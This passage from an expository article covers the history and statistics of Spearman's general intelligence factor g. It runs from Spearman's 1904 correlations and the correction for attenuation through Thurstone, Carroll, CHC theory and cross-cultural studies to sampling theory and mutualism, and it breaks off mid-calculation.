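# Spearman's g and the positive manifold in human intelligence testing

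## The positive manifold and Spearman's two-factor theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A pupil near the top of the class in mathematics is usually above average in French, and adults with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at puzzles that involve no words. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between test scores the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 and attributed it to one general ability used in all intellectual work. The letter g now stands for the statistical factor that summarises what all the tests in a varied battery share.

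Discussions of g often conflate three claims: that test scores correlate positively, that one general factor describes those correlations well, and that one cause produces them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the correlations could all be positive without fitting a single factor, and a single factor could fit them closely even if they had many separate causes. Spearman came close to making all three claims in a single paper, using data from very few children, so the figures are worth examining carefully.

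According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), Spearman was an army officer who resigned his commission in 1898, began graduate training at 34 under Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig, and published two papers in 1904 while still a student. One explained how to measure the association between two variables and how to allow for unreliable measurement. The other, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904), applied those methods to schoolchildren.

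### Correlation, reliability and factors

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets match perfectly, at 0 one score doesn't help predict the other, and below 0 high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Height and weight, for example, correlated 0.66 among 120 Columbia University students whom Clark Wissler studied around 1900. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common, which for height and weight was a little under half.

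Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing agree, and it too is usually expressed as a correlation. At one of Spearman's schools, two examination papers in the same subject correlated 0.86 on average. At the other, two pupils independently ranked their schoolmates for common sense, and their rankings correlated only 0.64.

Reliability matters because random error pulls correlations towards zero. Testing more people does not cure this, since each new person brings new error. Spearman's remedy, the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were free of random error:

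corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Spearman tested his correction for measurement error on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's sets of hits correlated 0.74 with one another, the woman's 0.36, and the man's with the woman's 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, the correct answer, because both had aimed at the same bands.

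Factor analysis accounts for many correlations in terms of a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of its relation to that factor, and its g loading is its correlation with g.

### The evidence against a general ability

When Spearman began, the best evidence seemed to count against him. Psychologists had built laboratory tests of simple processes, such as reaction time or the ability to tell two weights apart, hoping the results would indicate intelligence in ordinary life. Wissler's study of Columbia students was the first to check this with proper correlation coefficients. Among 252 students, reaction time and speed at marking the A's on a sheet correlated −0.05. Correlations between six tests and college standing ranged from −0.09 to 0.19. Spearman put the average correlation at 0.06 between the tests and college standing,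 and at 0.09 among the tests themselves.

College marks, by contrast, did correlate with one another, from 0.30 for French and rhetoric to 0.75 for Latin and Greek. Even the gymnasium grade, which depended mainly on attendance, correlated 0.53 with the average grade, suggesting that diligence may have contributed to the correlations among marks. Wissler wrote that if the results were final, a person would be "the algebraic sum of a vast array of small abilities".

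Spearman attributed the low correlations to flaws in the study. University students are a selected group, more alike in ability than the population they come from, and a narrower range of ability makes correlations smaller. The procedure was also hurried, with examiners taking students three at a time through 22 tests in 45 minutes and using spare moments to record the shape of each student's nose, ears and lips. Measurement error lowered the correlations further, and nobody had corrected for it.

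Measurement error alone cannot explain the low correlations. If the laboratory tests had a reliability of 0.5 and college standing one of 0.9, correcting for error would raise a correlation of 0.06 only to 0.09. Wissler's monograph allows a partial check for reaction time. Students' first and fifth trials correlated at 0.31, and their fourth and fifth at 0.55, so single trials were noisy but far from pure noise. Either selection and poor procedure explain most of the weakness of the correlations, as Spearman's account would require, or these simple tests really had little to do with college grades.

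Spearman had a stronger case when he turned to earlier studies that had reported no correlation coefficients. J. Gilbert had described a very noticeable link between quick reactions and brightness in over a thousand children, but Spearman calculated an average correlation of 0.19. Seashore, at the University of Iowa, had denied any relation between pitch discrimination and mental ability, but Spearman calculated a correlation of 0.24 from the published table, or 0.35 after allowing for the mix of younger and older children.

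### Two schools

Spearman's own data came from two very different schools. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested the 24 oldest pupils one by one to find the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each could detect. He used a plucked one-stringed instrument for pitch, photographic cards in graded greys for brightness, and identical-looking cartridges for weight. He set each child's threshold at the difference the child judged correctly about eight times in ten. He measured intelligence with three rankings. One covered cleverness in school, and for the other two, the oldest pupil and the second oldest each ranked the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school". All nine correlations between the senses and the rankings were positive, ranging from 0.25 to 0.47 with an average of 0.38.

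At the second school, which prepared boys for Harrow, Spearman gave 33 boys a group test of pitch and compared the results with their examination places in Classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age. Musical training strongly affects pitch discrimination, so he then dropped the eleven boys who were not taking music lessons. This left about 22 boys for the school's main correlations.

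Two other sets of results with children fitted less well. Spearman gave a group test of pitch to the next 36 children at the village school, but he had intelligence gradings only for the older ones. Among those, pitch discrimination correlated −0.25 with intelligence, which his corrections for error and age changed to +0.41. Tests of light and weight at the preparatory school gave correlations of 0.13 and 0.12. He set these aside because the boys had passed the cards and weights round the room and no master had stayed to keep order. But he decided himself which sessions had gone badly, and with so few children his decisions affected the outcome.

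### A correlation above 1

An average correlation of 0.38 is a moderate association. Spearman turned it into an identity by giving the correction a second use. He treated pitch, light and weight as three imperfect measurements of one thing, "general discrimination", and the rankings as imperfect measurements of another, "general intelligence". In place of ordinary reliabilities he put the average correlations within each group, 0.55 for the intelligence rankings and 0.25 for the senses:

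0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) = 0.38 / 0.371 = 1.02

Spearman reported a ratio of 1.01. The reasoning behind this step is sound as far as it goes. If one ability ran through all six measures and everything else in each measure was specific to that measure, pitch would correlate with light only through the shared ability, and the same would be true of pitch and school cleverness. Correlations between the two groups would then be about as large as the correlations within them predict, and the ratio would be near 1. If the sensory measures also shared something that the intelligence measures lacked, the ratio would fall below 1.

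For the preparatory school, where the two sensory measures were pitch and musical talent, the same calculation gives 0.56 / √(0.40 × 0.71), or 1.05 (Spearman reported 1.04). He concluded that the correspondence between general discrimination and general intelligence was "not appreciably less than absolute".

The figures cannot bear that much weight. Testa and Brandes (2024), in *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work, "'General Intelligence,' Objectively Determined and Measured"*, simulated unrelated measurements on 24 people and got correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.21. Half of all such chance correlations would lie beyond 0.14 in one direction or the other, whereas Spearman reckoned with 0.09. The positive association in the village probably survives this. The ratio is much more fragile, because it has the small and uncertain 0.25 in its denominator. Had the three senses correlated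 0.35 on average, the answer would have been 0.87; at 0.15 it would have been 1.32. (In Spearman's favour, the senses also averaged 0.25 in a mixed group of adults.)

No true correlation can exceed 1, so a value of 1.02 means either that chance has pushed the estimate up or that the assumptions are wrong. Spearman himself had described how the assumptions could fail. If pitch, light and weight are different functions, each related to intelligence for its own reasons, they will correlate weakly with one another, which makes the denominator too small and can make the estimate too high. As a safeguard, he used a second formula based on how much the correlation rises when several rankings are pooled. This formula tends to underestimate in that situation. For the village it gave 1.04 with three rankings pooled and 0.96 with two, which he averaged to 1.00. This is some reassurance, but 24 children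 were too few for either formula to distinguish a perfect correspondence from a strong one.

Elsewhere the corrected figures depend on reliabilities that Spearman had to assume. Among the musically trained boys, pitch discrimination correlated 0.68 with overall school standing, and 0.87 after correction. Spearman had only one set of pitch results, so he could not calculate the test's reliability. He used 0.64 instead, the agreement between the two village children who had ranked their schoolmates' common sense. A reliability of 0.80 would have given a corrected correlation of 0.78.

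### One factor and six measures

The pattern of the preparatory school's correlations is better evidence for a general factor. The correlations shown are uncorrected. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which Spearman had only for the four school subjects.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | (0.87) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
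| French | 0.83 | (0.84) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | (0.89) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | (0.88) | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, so together they form a small positive manifold. The values also fall, with a few ties, from left to right and from top to bottom, except that mathematics correlates more with music than with pitch. Spearman called this arrangement a hierarchy and took it as a sign of a single common function, present in each activity to a different degree. On this reading, pitch discrimination correlates with musical talent only because both draw on general intelligence, and it correlates more highly with Classics because Classics draws on general intelligence most.

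His two-factor theory, which he set out at length in a book of 1927, makes the idea exact. The two factors are g and a part specific to each test. With scores on a standard scale, a person's score on test 1 is

score₁ = a₁ × g + s₁

where a₁ is the test's g loading and s₁ is the specific part, unrelated to g and to the specific part of any other test. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, r₁₂ = a₁ × a₂. A test with a high loading will correlate well with everything, and one with a low loading poorly with everything, which produces the hierarchy.

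The table comes close to this. Six loadings (0.95 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.74 for mathematics, 0.68 for pitch and 0.65 for music), multiplied in pairs, reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06. Spearman's own estimates are higher for most of the activities because he corrected for error first: 0.99 for Classics, 0.94 for pitch, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. In the village school, pitch reached only 0.72, which he attributed to the children's lack of practice.

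A sharper test needs no estimate of the loadings. Take any four measures. Under the model,

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = (a₁a₃)(a₂a₄)

Both products contain the same four loadings, so one minus the other is zero. Psychologists later named this quantity the tetrad difference. (The 1904 paper has the hierarchy but not the term.) For Classics, French, English and mathematics it is

0.83 × 0.64 − 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.009

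which is about as near to zero as anyone could ask. Four tests allow three such comparisons, however, and the other two for the same subjects come to 0.06 and 0.05. For Classics, French, pitch and music, one of the three is

0.83 × 0.40 − 0.63 × 0.65 = −0.08

The difference is negative because the correlation between pitch and music, 0.40, is too low for the model; the other three correlations imply about 0.49. This is a little surprising, because if pitch and music shared some auditory talent beyond g, their correlation would be too high and the difference would be positive. The same low value gives an impossible squared loading for Classics, 0.66 × 0.63 / 0.40 = 1.04, if one solves for it from the correlations of Classics with pitch and music.

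Chance could easily explain all of this. With 22 boys, a correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of nearly 0.2, enough by itself to move the last tetrad difference by about 0.15. The same uncertainty makes the near-zero result for the school subjects much weaker evidence. The printed school data also have problems, which the psychologist Raymond Fancher examined in 1985. One general factor describes the table well, but samples of this size could hardly have ruled out a rival description. A good fit also doesn't identify a cause, and Godfrey Thomson doubted that g was anything more than a mathematical artefact. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) is about his long dispute with Spearman.

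### Latin and French

Spearman found an exception to the two-factor pattern in his own data. He split the language examinations into parts and compared two Latin papers, translation and grammar, with two French ones, prose and dictation. The Latin papers correlated 0.66 with each other, the French papers 0.71, and the Latin with the French 0.59 on average. The sum that had given 1.02 in the village now gave

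0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86

The square of that correlation is 0.74, so about a quarter of what the two Latin papers had in common was missing from the French ones, and vice versa. A model with only g and test-specific parts cannot account for something that the two Latin papers share with each other but not with the French ones. Explaining it requires a group factor, which is a factor shared by some but not all tests in a battery.

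Spearman treated the case as a limit on the theory, which arises when two activities are similar enough. He therefore restricted his general law to branches of intellectual activity that were "at all dissimilar", and he wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted it even as a general principle. He also hedged on what the law described, writing that dissimilar activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

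## Group factors and the hierarchy of abilities

While batteries were small, Spearman could treat Latin and French as an exception. Psychologists found many more such exceptions when they gave larger and more varied batteries. For example, two vocabulary tests correlate more highly than their g loadings imply, as do two tests of mentally rotating shapes. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, the extra correlation can come from shared material, such as words, numbers or pictures, or from a shared operation, such as memorising.

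The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone took this up in his 1933 presidential address to the American Psychological Association. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he argued that the tetrad test usually succeeded only because investigators had chosen tests with a single thing in common, or had discarded those that spoiled the result. He reanalysed 20 tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman's theory, for which Stephenson had computed some 15,000 tetrad differences. Thurstone needed two factors to account for the tests, which fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown took one cluster to represent g, but Thurstone saw no statistical reason to prefer it to the other.

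Thurstone thought the positive correlations among intelligence tests were enough to justify assuming a common factor. But he objected that this factor changed with the choice of tests, and that one factor was rarely sufficient.

### Rotation and the primary mental abilities

When an analysis has two or more factors, many different sets of loadings can produce the same correlations. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate 0.58 with each other, as do two spatial tests, and that each verbal test correlates 0.40 with each spatial test. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, because it would require the tetrad difference, 0.58 × 0.58 − 0.40 × 0.40, to be zero, and it is about 0.18. Two factors can produce the pattern in at least three ways.

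| Description | Loadings of each verbal test | Loadings of each spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a verbal–spatial contrast | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and −0.30 |
| A mainly verbal and a mainly spatial factor, uncorrelated | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.71 |
| A verbal and a spatial factor that correlate 0.69 | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 |

With uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For a verbal and a spatial test, the general factor and the contrast give

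0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × (−0.30) = 0.40

and the mainly verbal and mainly spatial factors give

0.71 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.71 = 0.40

With correlated factors, the correlation between tests of different kinds is 0.76 × 0.69 × 0.76, again 0.40. All three descriptions also give 0.58 for tests of the same kind, so more data from these four tests could not distinguish between them.

Thurstone explained this geometrically. Each test is an arrow, the correlations determine the angles between the arrows, and the factors are axes that the analyst draws through them. Rotating the axes changes the loadings but not the correlations. He compared the choice of axes to choosing whether to describe a moving particle by one force or by three, which is "entirely a matter of convenience for us".

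To make the choice less arbitrary, Thurstone proposed rotating the axes until each test loads on as few factors as possible and close to zero on the others, a rule he called simple structure. The correlated factors in the example meet this rule perfectly. But because the rule steers away from any factor on which every test loads, an analyst who follows it will not find a general factor among the first set of factors, however strongly the tests correlate.

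Thurstone applied the method on his largest scale in his 1938 monograph on primary mental abilities. About 240 students took a battery of 56 tests, by most accounts. Thurstone found no general factor. The abilities he named are usually listed as seven: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

Thurstone's University of Chicago colleagues Holzinger and Harman reanalyzed the same correlations, from what they counted as 57 tests, in *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses* (1938). They used a bifactor model, in which every test loads on one general factor and also on a group factor, and none of the factors correlate. Their group factors agreed very closely with Thurstone's descriptions of his. The group factors therefore appeared under both methods, but whether g appeared depended on the method.

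### A general factor among the primary abilities

Thurstone's position softened when he stopped requiring the factors to be uncorrelated. He had already noticed in 1934 that clusters of mental tests correlate with one another, as they must if all the tests correlate. If primary abilities correlate, an analyst can factor those correlations too. In *Second-Order Factors*, Thurstone (1944) called the result a second-order factor and suggested that it might reconcile the rival theories of intelligence.

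Thurstone illustrated second-order factors with a collection of rectangular boxes. Each box stood for a person, and each measurement of it (the diagonal of the front, the area of the top, the length of an edge) stood for a test score. Factor analysis recovered length, width and height. These three factors were correlated, because longer boxes tend to be wider and taller, and their correlations gave a single second-order factor, size, which is a combination of the three dimensions rather than a fourth one.

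In the example with four tests, the verbal and spatial factors correlate 0.69. If both load equally on g, each loading is √0.69, or 0.83, and every test has a g loading of 0.83 × 0.76 = 0.63. g therefore accounts for 0.63², or 40%, of the differences between people on each test. The part of verbal or spatial ability that is separate from g accounts for another 18%, and the rest is specific to the test or error. The same data can thus be described with no general factor or with g as the largest factor.

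Thurstone gave two warnings about second-order factors. First, primary abilities might correlate only because of how the investigator selected the people, so a second-order factor deserves a causal explanation only if it recurs in groups selected in different ways. Second, one common factor can nearly always account for the correlations among just three primary abilities, so a study of only three hardly tests whether a common factor underlies them.

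Models of this kind, in which g affects test scores only through the group factors, are called higher-order models. They imply that the ratio of variance due to g to variance due to the group factor is the same for all tests of one ability. The bifactor model drops that restriction. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports a better fit for the bifactor model in more than 90% of comparisons, and treats the higher-order model as the relic of a compromise between Spearman's side and Thurstone's. But a less restricted model will usually fit better whether or not it is true, so this result is weak evidence about how abilities are organised.

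### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, divided the general factor into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems that depend little on prior knowledge, such as finding the rule in a series of shapes. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill in using it, which vocabulary tests measure well. The two correlate substantially among adults of the same age, but fluid ability typically declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold steady or keep growing for decades.

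Cattell's student John Horn added abilities such as visual processing, auditory processing, short-term memory and speed, and he refused to put g above them. He argued that if abilities rise and fall at different ages, and respond differently to brain injury and schooling, then a total that mixes them does not measure any one function. He also repeated Thurstone's objection that a different mixture of tests produces a different general factor.

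The developmental argument is good evidence that several processes are at work, but it does not rule out a general factor. Height and weight, for example, still correlate even though adults go on gaining weight long after they stop growing taller. Researchers have since tested the complaint about mixtures directly.

### Carroll's three strata

By the 1980s, researchers had done hundreds of factor analyses, which used different methods and were hard to compare. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in a uniform way. The data sets came from 19 countries and had appeared between 1925 and 1987, according to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*.

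For each data set, Carroll extracted factors and rotated them to simple structure, letting them correlate. If they did, he factored their correlations, and he repeated this step if the data allowed. He then applied the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which re-expresses the hierarchy as uncorrelated factors of differing breadth. The same calculation turned a loading of 0.76 on verbal ability into loadings of 0.63 on g and 0.42 on a verbal factor separate from g.

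Carroll sorted the factors into three levels, or strata. The bottom stratum has around 70 narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span. The middle stratum has eight broad abilities: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, cognitive speed and processing speed. The top stratum is g. Philip Vernon had proposed a three-level hierarchy in Britain decades earlier, but Carroll supported his with much more evidence.

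Carroll was more confident that the data contained a general factor than that this factor was an ability. Beaujean (2015), in *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence*, quotes his requirement that g should be "a true ability, independent of lower-order factors", and not just a measure of the association among them, which common learning might produce. Carroll later wrote that nobody had adequately demonstrated this, and that g might be a "mathematical artifact". The evidence for the top stratum was also weaker than the number of data sets suggests, because many of the older studies had too few tests to yield enough group factors for a sound estimate of g.

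Carroll had little hesitation in rejecting Horn's alternative, a model without g. In 2003 he analysed 16 and then 29 tests from the American Woodcock–Johnson battery, and each time found a large g along with eight or nine narrower factors. He thought it would be hard to maintain that the g factors from the two analyses were different, and wrote that Horn had "succeeded in persuading himself and many others" to deny g.

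### One label for several theories

Most current intelligence tests take their structure from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which is named after researchers who disagreed about g. McGrew (2023) reports in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that Richard Woodcock, the senior author of the Woodcock–Johnson, persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept the umbrella term in 1999. Its main purpose was to help teams working on two test batteries communicate. Horn and Carroll never set out an agreed theory in a joint paper, and both were soon irritated that the label implied they had one.

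CHC theory combined the broad abilities on which Horn and Carroll largely agreed, and the list has grown since. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, counts 16 in an updated version:

- fluid reasoning, short-term memory, and long-term storage and retrieval
- crystallized intelligence, specialised knowledge, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing
- visual, auditory, olfactory, tactile and kinaesthetic abilities
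- psychomotor ability, psychomotor speed, processing speed, and speed of reaction and decision

Later revisions split long-term storage from retrieval and add emotional intelligence. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a CHC model with nine broad abilities. Counts of broad abilities range from nine to more than sixteen, so the middle level is evidently less settled than it appears in the standard diagrams.

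McGrew proposes speaking of Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theories in the plural. Carroll put g at the top of the hierarchy, while Horn put no factor above the broad abilities. Cattell came to believe in several general capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval and speed, each of which limits performance on nearly all mental tasks. The proposal is sensible because a psychologist who uses a CHC test accepts a set of broad abilities but need not take a position on g.

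McGrew also finished an analysis that he and Carroll had begun a few weeks before Carroll died in 2003. It covered 46 Woodcock–Johnson tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The final model had a general factor and ten broad factors. The tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 were at least 0.50. McGrew reads this as support for Carroll over Horn. However, the test authors had used the Cattell–Horn theory to design earlier versions of the battery, so finding that theory's broad abilities in the battery's data is only modest evidence for them. McGrew accepts that this criticism had some merit in the early years, but considers it moot now that analyses of other batteries have found a similar structure.

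### How many broad abilities are there?

In the 46-test analysis, one model separated cognitive speed from speed on academic tasks such as reading or arithmetic. When McGrew tried a higher-order model, the two factors correlated negatively, which made no sense, so he merged them. This illustrates a general problem with factor analysis, which can split an ability more finely than the data warrant.

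In *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed a selection of Carroll's data sets using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies a model in advance and checks how well it reproduces the correlations. They concluded that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad factors in most of these data sets.

Benson and colleagues also asked how much a clinician can learn from a broad-ability score beyond g. They used omega, a statistic that estimates how much of the variation in a combined score comes from a given factor. In the four-test example, g accounts for about 51% of the variation in the combined score on the two verbal tests, and the separate verbal factor accounts for about 23%. A psychologist who used that score to measure verbal ability would therefore be measuring mostly g. Benson and colleagues found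 that almost all of Carroll's broad factors had little or no interpretive value beyond g, and they advised clinicians to concentrate on the general score.

A published correction complicates this a little, because most of the omega values in one table were wrong. The corrected values for processing speed and visual ability are relatively high and exceed those for g. Speed was also distinct from g in McGrew's analysis, where a test of quickly marking pairs of pictures loaded 0.79 on the speed factor after g was removed. Separate scores are easier to justify for these two abilities than for most of the others. Abilities with low omega values may still be real, because two or three short tests may measure them too poorly to distinguish them from g.

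### Is it the same g in every battery?

The claim that g changes with the choice of tests is easy to check in principle. Give the same people several batteries, extract g from each, and correlate the results. Wendy Johnson and colleagues did this in *Just One g* (2004), using 436 adults from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. The adults had taken 42 tests in three batteries that different authors had compiled. The correlations between the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. (Factors are free of measurement error, so ordinary total scores from the batteries would agree less closely.)

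Four years later the same group reported on 500 Dutch seamen who had taken five batteries. These included few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The g factors from the different batteries correlated at 0.95 or higher, except in comparisons with Cattell's Culture Fair Test, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. That test has only four parts, all of them similar reasoning puzzles. Thurstone and Horn were therefore right about narrow batteries, but once a battery is reasonably varied, its exact contents make very little difference to g. This would be expected if g were a single ability, but also if every broad battery drew on much the same set of separate abilities.

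Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, argue for two general factors, but they start from a different problem and do not dispute these correlations. Among broad abilities, fluid reasoning often has the highest loading on g, sometimes so high that the two are indistinguishable. Among individual tests, vocabulary and knowledge tend to have the highest g loadings. Both can be true because a test's g loading is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. If fluid reasoning loads 1.00 on g and a puzzle test loads 0.65 on fluid reasoning, the puzzle test's g loading is 0.65. A vocabulary test that loads 0.85 on crystallized intelligence, which itself loads 0.85 on g, has a higher g loading of 0.72.

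Sarraf and colleagues argue that no single puzzle captures everything in fluid reasoning, while a vocabulary test reflects the combined result of many learning processes. They propose that one g underlies fluid reasoning and that a second, which they describe as weak, arises from the connections among knowledge tests. Their evidence includes a network analysis, in which 12 knowledge measures were more tightly connected than 12 fluid reasoning measures, and a meta-analysis of four genetically informed studies.

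Their starting point also depends on the battery. Caemmerer and colleagues analyzed six batteries in 2020 and found fluid reasoning indistinguishable from g. In McGrew's higher-order analysis of the 46 tests, however, fluid reasoning loaded only 0.83 on g, below crystallized intelligence at 0.89 and short-term memory at 0.85. Explaining the paradox may therefore not require a second general factor.

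### Beyond Western countries

Most of the countries in Carroll's survey were European or English-speaking, so g could in principle be a product of their schools. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, collected existing test data from places where g should be hardest to find if it is culture-bound. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on each of 97 data sets from 31 countries in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, covering more than 50,000 people in total. If a data set gave several factors, they then factor-analyzed those factors.

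A single factor emerged immediately in 71 of the 97 data sets. Another 23 gave a single second-order factor, which brings the total to 94, or 97%. On average, the first factor accounted for about 46% of the variation in scores, much as in Western samples. A smaller study, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador and found that all 55 correlations were positive.

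Warne told Utah Valley University's news service that the 94 data sets had "demonstrated the existence of intelligence". That claim goes further than the method allows, because any set of tests with solidly positive correlations will yield a large first factor, and a short battery is unlikely to yield a second. The 97 data sets do establish that the positive manifold also occurs outside Western countries, which is a substantial finding given how different the tests and the people were. They do not establish whether a particular test measures the same ability in Ghana as in Guatemala, which would require comparing how the same test items function in both countries.

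## Whether g is a cause: Jensen's case and the rival explanations

Neither the positive manifold nor the good fit of a general factor shows why mental tests correlate. Spearman's own answer, which he set out in the 1920s, was that g is a "mental energy" available to the whole brain, which powers separate engines for particular tasks. Nobody has found such an energy, but the American psychologist Arthur Jensen gave the idea a modern form. Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, called g "a biologically based variable" and drew on studies of reaction time, brain size and heredity. His case comes down to four premises:

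1. Scores on mental tests all correlate positively with one another.
2. One general factor summarises those correlations.
3. A common cause is the best explanation of that factor.
4. The higher a test's g loading, the more closely the test correlates with biological measures such as brain size.

Jensen concluded that g is a real property of the brain. He compared it to a battery that runs two electric motors, which share no parts but both slow down as the battery runs low. But he wrote that the brain mechanisms behind g "need not be unitary", and his candidates included the speed of nerve signals, the branching of nerve cells and the insulation of their fibres.

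Joy Paul Guilford, who directed aviation psychology for the US Air Force during the Second World War, disputed the positive manifold itself. He reviewed 7,082 correlations among his own tests and concluded that about 24% were not significantly above zero. Jensen replied that Air Force personnel were a selected group, that the scores contained measurement error, and that some of the tests measured "divergent thinking" rather than ability. After corrections for selection and error, every correlation was positive and the average was 0.45.

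### What a general factor can show

It is true that one factor summarises the correlations, but this is partly a matter of arithmetic. The simplest summary is the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, a table of wholly positive correlations always yields a first component on which every test loads positively. If ten tests all correlate 0.4 with one another, the component's share of the variation is

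(1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.46

or 46%, whatever made the tests correlate. This happens to match the average that Warne and Burningham found in their non-Western data sets. As Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, put it, g follows mathematically from the positive manifold but is "not a necessary explanation" of it.

Heene (2008), in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh*, argued that Spearman's g does not exist. Larger batteries had refuted Spearman's claim that tests share nothing except g, and Heene accused Jensen and others of replacing that claim with one that no data could refute, since every table of correlations has a largest component. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a large first component as evidence of a common cause, but it is a weaker argument against g itself. Jensen accepted group factors, and the positive correlations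 still need an explanation because arithmetic does not guarantee them.

Heene also showed that two batteries can have identical loadings even though their first components are uncorrelated. But the studies that found the same g in different batteries correlated the factors themselves, not just the loadings.

Critics often call Jensen's view reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a thing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses two examples to explain the difference between a cause and a summary. Readings from several mediocre thermometers correlate because temperature causes all of them. An economic index summarises many related figures but does not cause them. Factor analysis could produce a single factor in either case, so it cannot settle whether g is more like temperature or the index.

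### Sampling theory

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. In his model, the mind contains a great many independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Any two tests will share some bonds, so their scores will correlate.

If there are 1,000 equally important elements, and one test draws on 640 of them and another on 490, they will share about 640 × 0.49 = 314 by chance. Their expected correlation is

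314 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56

A test that draws on 360 elements would correlate 0.48 with the 640-element test and 0.42 with the 490-element one. One common factor would produce the same correlations if the tests' loadings on it were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the square roots of 64%, 49% and 36%. Thomson showed the same thing by throwing dice, which produced the hierarchy that Spearman had taken as a sign of g.

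Jensen thought that some correlations between tests don't fit this theory. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should draw on many of the same elements, yet they correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with copying patterns in coloured blocks. Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern, contain very little information but have some of the highest g loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that solving the matrices takes several abilities, and they doubt that all of Jensen's examples are robust. Their reply about the matrices seems right, because a test with simple content can still require many mental processes.

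Brain damage is a harder problem for Thomson's sampling theory, because it sometimes destroys one ability and spares others that normally correlate highly with it. If a test draws on a random 49% of all elements, about half of the elements that damage removes from any other test should belong to it too, so its scores should also fall. Purely random sampling therefore looks wrong. It also doesn't explain group factors. Thomson never said what the elements were, and the psychologist Jane Loevinger complained that no conceivable evidence could therefore count for or against the theory.

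### Mutualism

Abilities may also correlate because they help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), turned this idea into a mathematical model called mutualism, adapted from ecology. A lake's water quality, plant life and fish stocks may all be good because they support one another, without any single "lake factor" causing all three.

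In the model, each ability grows until it reaches a level that depends on its own resources, K, and on the help it gets from other abilities. For two abilities with a coupling of 0.3, the final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + 0.3 × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + 0.3 × x₁

Solving these gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.3K₂) / 0.91, and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ exchanged. Each ability therefore ends up reflecting the resources of both. If the two resources are independent and vary equally, the final abilities correlate

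(2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55

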